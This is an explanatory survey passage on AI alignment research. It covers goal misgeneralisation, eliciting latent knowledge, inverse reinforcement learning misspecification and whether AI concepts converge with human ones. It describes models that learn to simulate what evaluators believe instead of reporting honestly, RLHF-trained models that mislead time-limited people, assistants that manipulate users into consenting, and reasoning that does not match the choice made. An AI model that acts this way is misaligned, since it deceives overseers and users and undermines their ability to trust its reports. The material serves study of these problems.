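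Predicting which feature a network will value is still difficult. Brown and Young's networks mostly generalised by shape, but the network that preferred the yellow gem generalised by colour. Brown and Young developed a method that predicts a network's preferences from its training history, but so far it covers only small mazes.

Better concepts can also make a bad goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of the world and a model of rewards. If the model of rewards is biased, improving the model of the world makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

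These experiments give only indirect evidence of how a change of concepts affects a goal. Brown and Young changed the goal object, and Mishra and colleagues changed the position of the answers. In a direct test, researchers would record a system's choices, change how it represents the world without giving it new rewards, and then record its choices again.

### Asking a system what it knows

Feedback has another weakness when the system understands more than the people giving it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while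 the video still looks fine. The predictor must represent the trick in some way to forecast the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report honestly what it knows in such cases.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, and to train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well:

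- A direct translator converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks through the points for the diamond and reports where it is.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

They disagree only when a trick would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most.

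Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a formal version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. Suppose an engineer marks an AI system's judgements of whether code is correct, and makes no mistakes on the 1,000 pieces of code used in training. A system that reports its own best guess and a system that predicts the engineer's verdict can both get full marks. If the engineer would be wrong about some other code, and the training method doesn't favour either of two systems that perform equally well, training may produce the one that predicts the engineer's verdict. Feedback on behaviour alone therefore can't guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct.

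The problem is worse when the engineer's mistakes are predictable. If the engineer always misses one kind of bug, and 20 of the 1,000 pieces contain it, honest answers score 980, while predicting the engineer's judgments still scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable system will then be dishonest. Random slips don't have this effect, because the system can't learn to predict them. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found signs of this problem in a 2024 experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After training on human feedback, models were better at persuading people with limited time that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

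The theorem's proof uses two rules that agree on every training case and disagree elsewhere, so performance in training can't distinguish them. Similarly, no finite set of sums guarantees that a system has learned addition rather than a rule that differs from it on some sum the system hasn't seen. The theorem therefore rules out only certainty, and doesn't estimate how likely a dishonest system is. It is more worrying than the addition example because predicting the evaluator is a natural thing to learn rather than a contrived rule.

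The result also depends on the training method favouring neither system, at least as far as the developers know. Friedl and colleagues leave open whether a method that inspects the system's internal workings would favour one. Christiano and colleagues had already considered penalising complicated reporters. This could favour a direct translator, which needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of a person. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, so the penalty could end up favouring the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for limiting the reporter's computation, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work, though they also found ways this could fail.

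Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. An agent whose ontology has changed violates this assumption. The theorem shows that the problem arises even when everyone shares the same concepts. When they don't, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. For example, someone could ask a system whether the diamond is in the vault when nothing in its model corresponds to "diamond". The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work by Christiano and colleagues, *ARC's first technical report*, describes mapping between the developers' model of the world and the system's as the core difficulty.

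### Learning values by watching people

Instead of rewarding a system directly, developers can have it work out what people want from what they do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. The system needs a model of how values lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the system's model as a function $f$ from values to behaviour, and the real relationship as $g$. With enough data, the system settles on values that satisfy

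$$f(R_{\text{inferred}}) = g(R_{\text{true}}).$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, the inferred values may be wrong however much behaviour the system observes.

The simplest choice of $f$ assumes that people always act optimally. Another common choice, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they usually choose well but sometimes slip:

$$P(\text{action } a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is how good the action is and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks better actions. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, tea is better by 2 units, and if $\beta$ is 2, it is better by 1 unit. A system that gets $\beta$ wrong will misjudge how much the person prefers tea but will still rank the drinks correctly.

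According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the Boltzmann model tolerates errors in $\beta$, while the model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates essentially no errors. If the system needs only to find the best course of action, the Boltzmann model works for anyone whose most frequent choice in each situation is the best one. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far behaviour can differ from a model before the error in the inferred values exceeds a chosen limit.

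Skalse and Abate find that a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future is much more damaging. Suppose someone values A at 2 and B at 10, discounts by 20% a day, and can have either A now or B in ten days. B is worth about 1.1 to her today, so she takes A. A system that assumes she discounts by only 1% a day will conclude that A is worth at least 90% as much to her as B. If it could give her either one immediately, it might choose A.

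The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans give examples of the same problem. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a system that assumes she knew will infer that she wanted a walk. In their main example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last one. After six days, a system using a Boltzmann model assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it, the system attributes the whole episode to random error and returns to roughly its original estimate. A system that allows for people giving too much weight to immediate costs never assigns a high probability to her not caring. The Boltzmann model's tolerance for error doesn't help because Alice's most frequent choice is to wait, which isn't the best way to get what she wants.

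A system may predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A system that thinks she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days, while one that understands her plan but misjudges two of the days is right on only 98. Berk's theorem does not rule out this kind of error.

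Someone who understands her plan might also predict finer details, such as which parts of the task she skips. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but warn that simple models have sometimes predicted better than more realistic ones. Their example was language models that ignored grammar. Modern neural networks now predict better than those models, so the case for realistic models looks stronger than when they wrote.

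A system that infers values has one advantage over a system with a goal fixed by rewards. If it later acquires the concept of procrastination, it can go back to Alice's nine days and interpret them correctly. It can do this only if it has kept a record of what she did and its designers have left it uncertain enough about her values to revise its conclusions.

### How far the concepts are likely to diverge

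The size of the problem depends partly on how different an AI system's concepts become from ours. Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave a reason for optimism in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they are all modelling the same reality. They tested this by checking whether captioned pictures that a vision model treated as similar had captions that a language model treated as similar. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. If each model lists the ten nearest neighbours of an item, a score of 0.16 means the lists share between one and two neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

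Later work has been mixed. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between different models' representations of text without any matched examples, although the models had all learned from human writing. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score as more similar just because of their size. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the same items were still close neighbours across models.

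There is also a theoretical argument for convergence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment changes. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads to a given state. If the agent can pursue chains of up to $n$ goals, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction $\delta$, its behaviour determines an estimate of $P$ with an error of at most

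$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 201$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.05. Two such agents in the same environment must therefore roughly agree on what leads to what. But the theorem assumes a fixed set of states that the agent can fully observe. It doesn't show that two agents would divide the world into states in the same way, which is what matters for translating a goal. (Natural latents, where they exist, would provide more of that guarantee.)

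The best evidence for divergence comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess without human examples and became far better than any person by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2025) describes concepts, extracted from AlphaZero's internal activity, that seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters studied example positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four then did better on new positions. So AlphaZero had concepts that the grandmasters lacked but could learn. The result probably overstates how easily people can learn AlphaZero's concepts, because the study selected ones that another network could learn from examples.

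Language models start with concepts much closer to ours, because predicting human writing requires many of the distinctions people make. Training that rewards honesty can build on a concept of honesty the model already has, whereas the network playing CoinRun had to learn about coins from pixels. But human writing also teaches a model what people will believe and approve of, which makes it easier for the model to become a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues doubted that a complete change in physics was likely. They worried more about messy differences, in which parts of a system's thinking match no human abstraction, and thought existing language models might already contain some.

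For language models, the most likely disruption seems to be that familiar concepts keep working in ordinary cases but split or blur in unusual ones. Systems that learn mostly by trial and error, in areas people understand poorly, could develop concepts that differ much more from ours. Even if a system and its developers shared every concept, that wouldn't determine which goal the system learns. The models that chose A did so even though they could do arithmetic, and the theorem about honesty already assumes that the system and its developers share every variable.

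### Rules and reasons

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that AI systems will cause some of our concepts to split. Developers might train an assistant to get users' consent before it takes important actions, and count a user as consenting if they say yes. If the assistant learns to cultivate users' trust, they may agree to things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" then splits into saying yes and deciding freely. "Transparency" could similarly split into giving clear explanations and giving accurate ones.

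Spizzirri concludes that no fixed statement of values is enough for a highly autonomous system, and that its values have to keep developing. He also doubts that more feedback from people would help, because they would express it in the old vocabulary. That doubt seems too pessimistic, because he describes both splits in ordinary English, so developers could ask people about them as soon as someone notices them. Noticing them is the harder problem. A system whose values keep developing could also drift away from what people want, so it would still need some standard for telling an improvement from a mistake.

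OpenAI has moved partway from rules to reasons. Its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, combines general principles with specific rules and gives reasons for many of the rules. An assistant that knew why it should ask for consent would have some basis for deciding that a manipulated "yes" doesn't count, just as someone who knows why the programmers wanted diamonds can decide whether carbon-14 matters.

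But a model also learns its reasons through training, and feedback may teach it to give the reasons that evaluators like. Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee a good choice. In one of Mishra and colleagues' examples, the model explicitly rejected option A in its written reasoning but chose it anyway.
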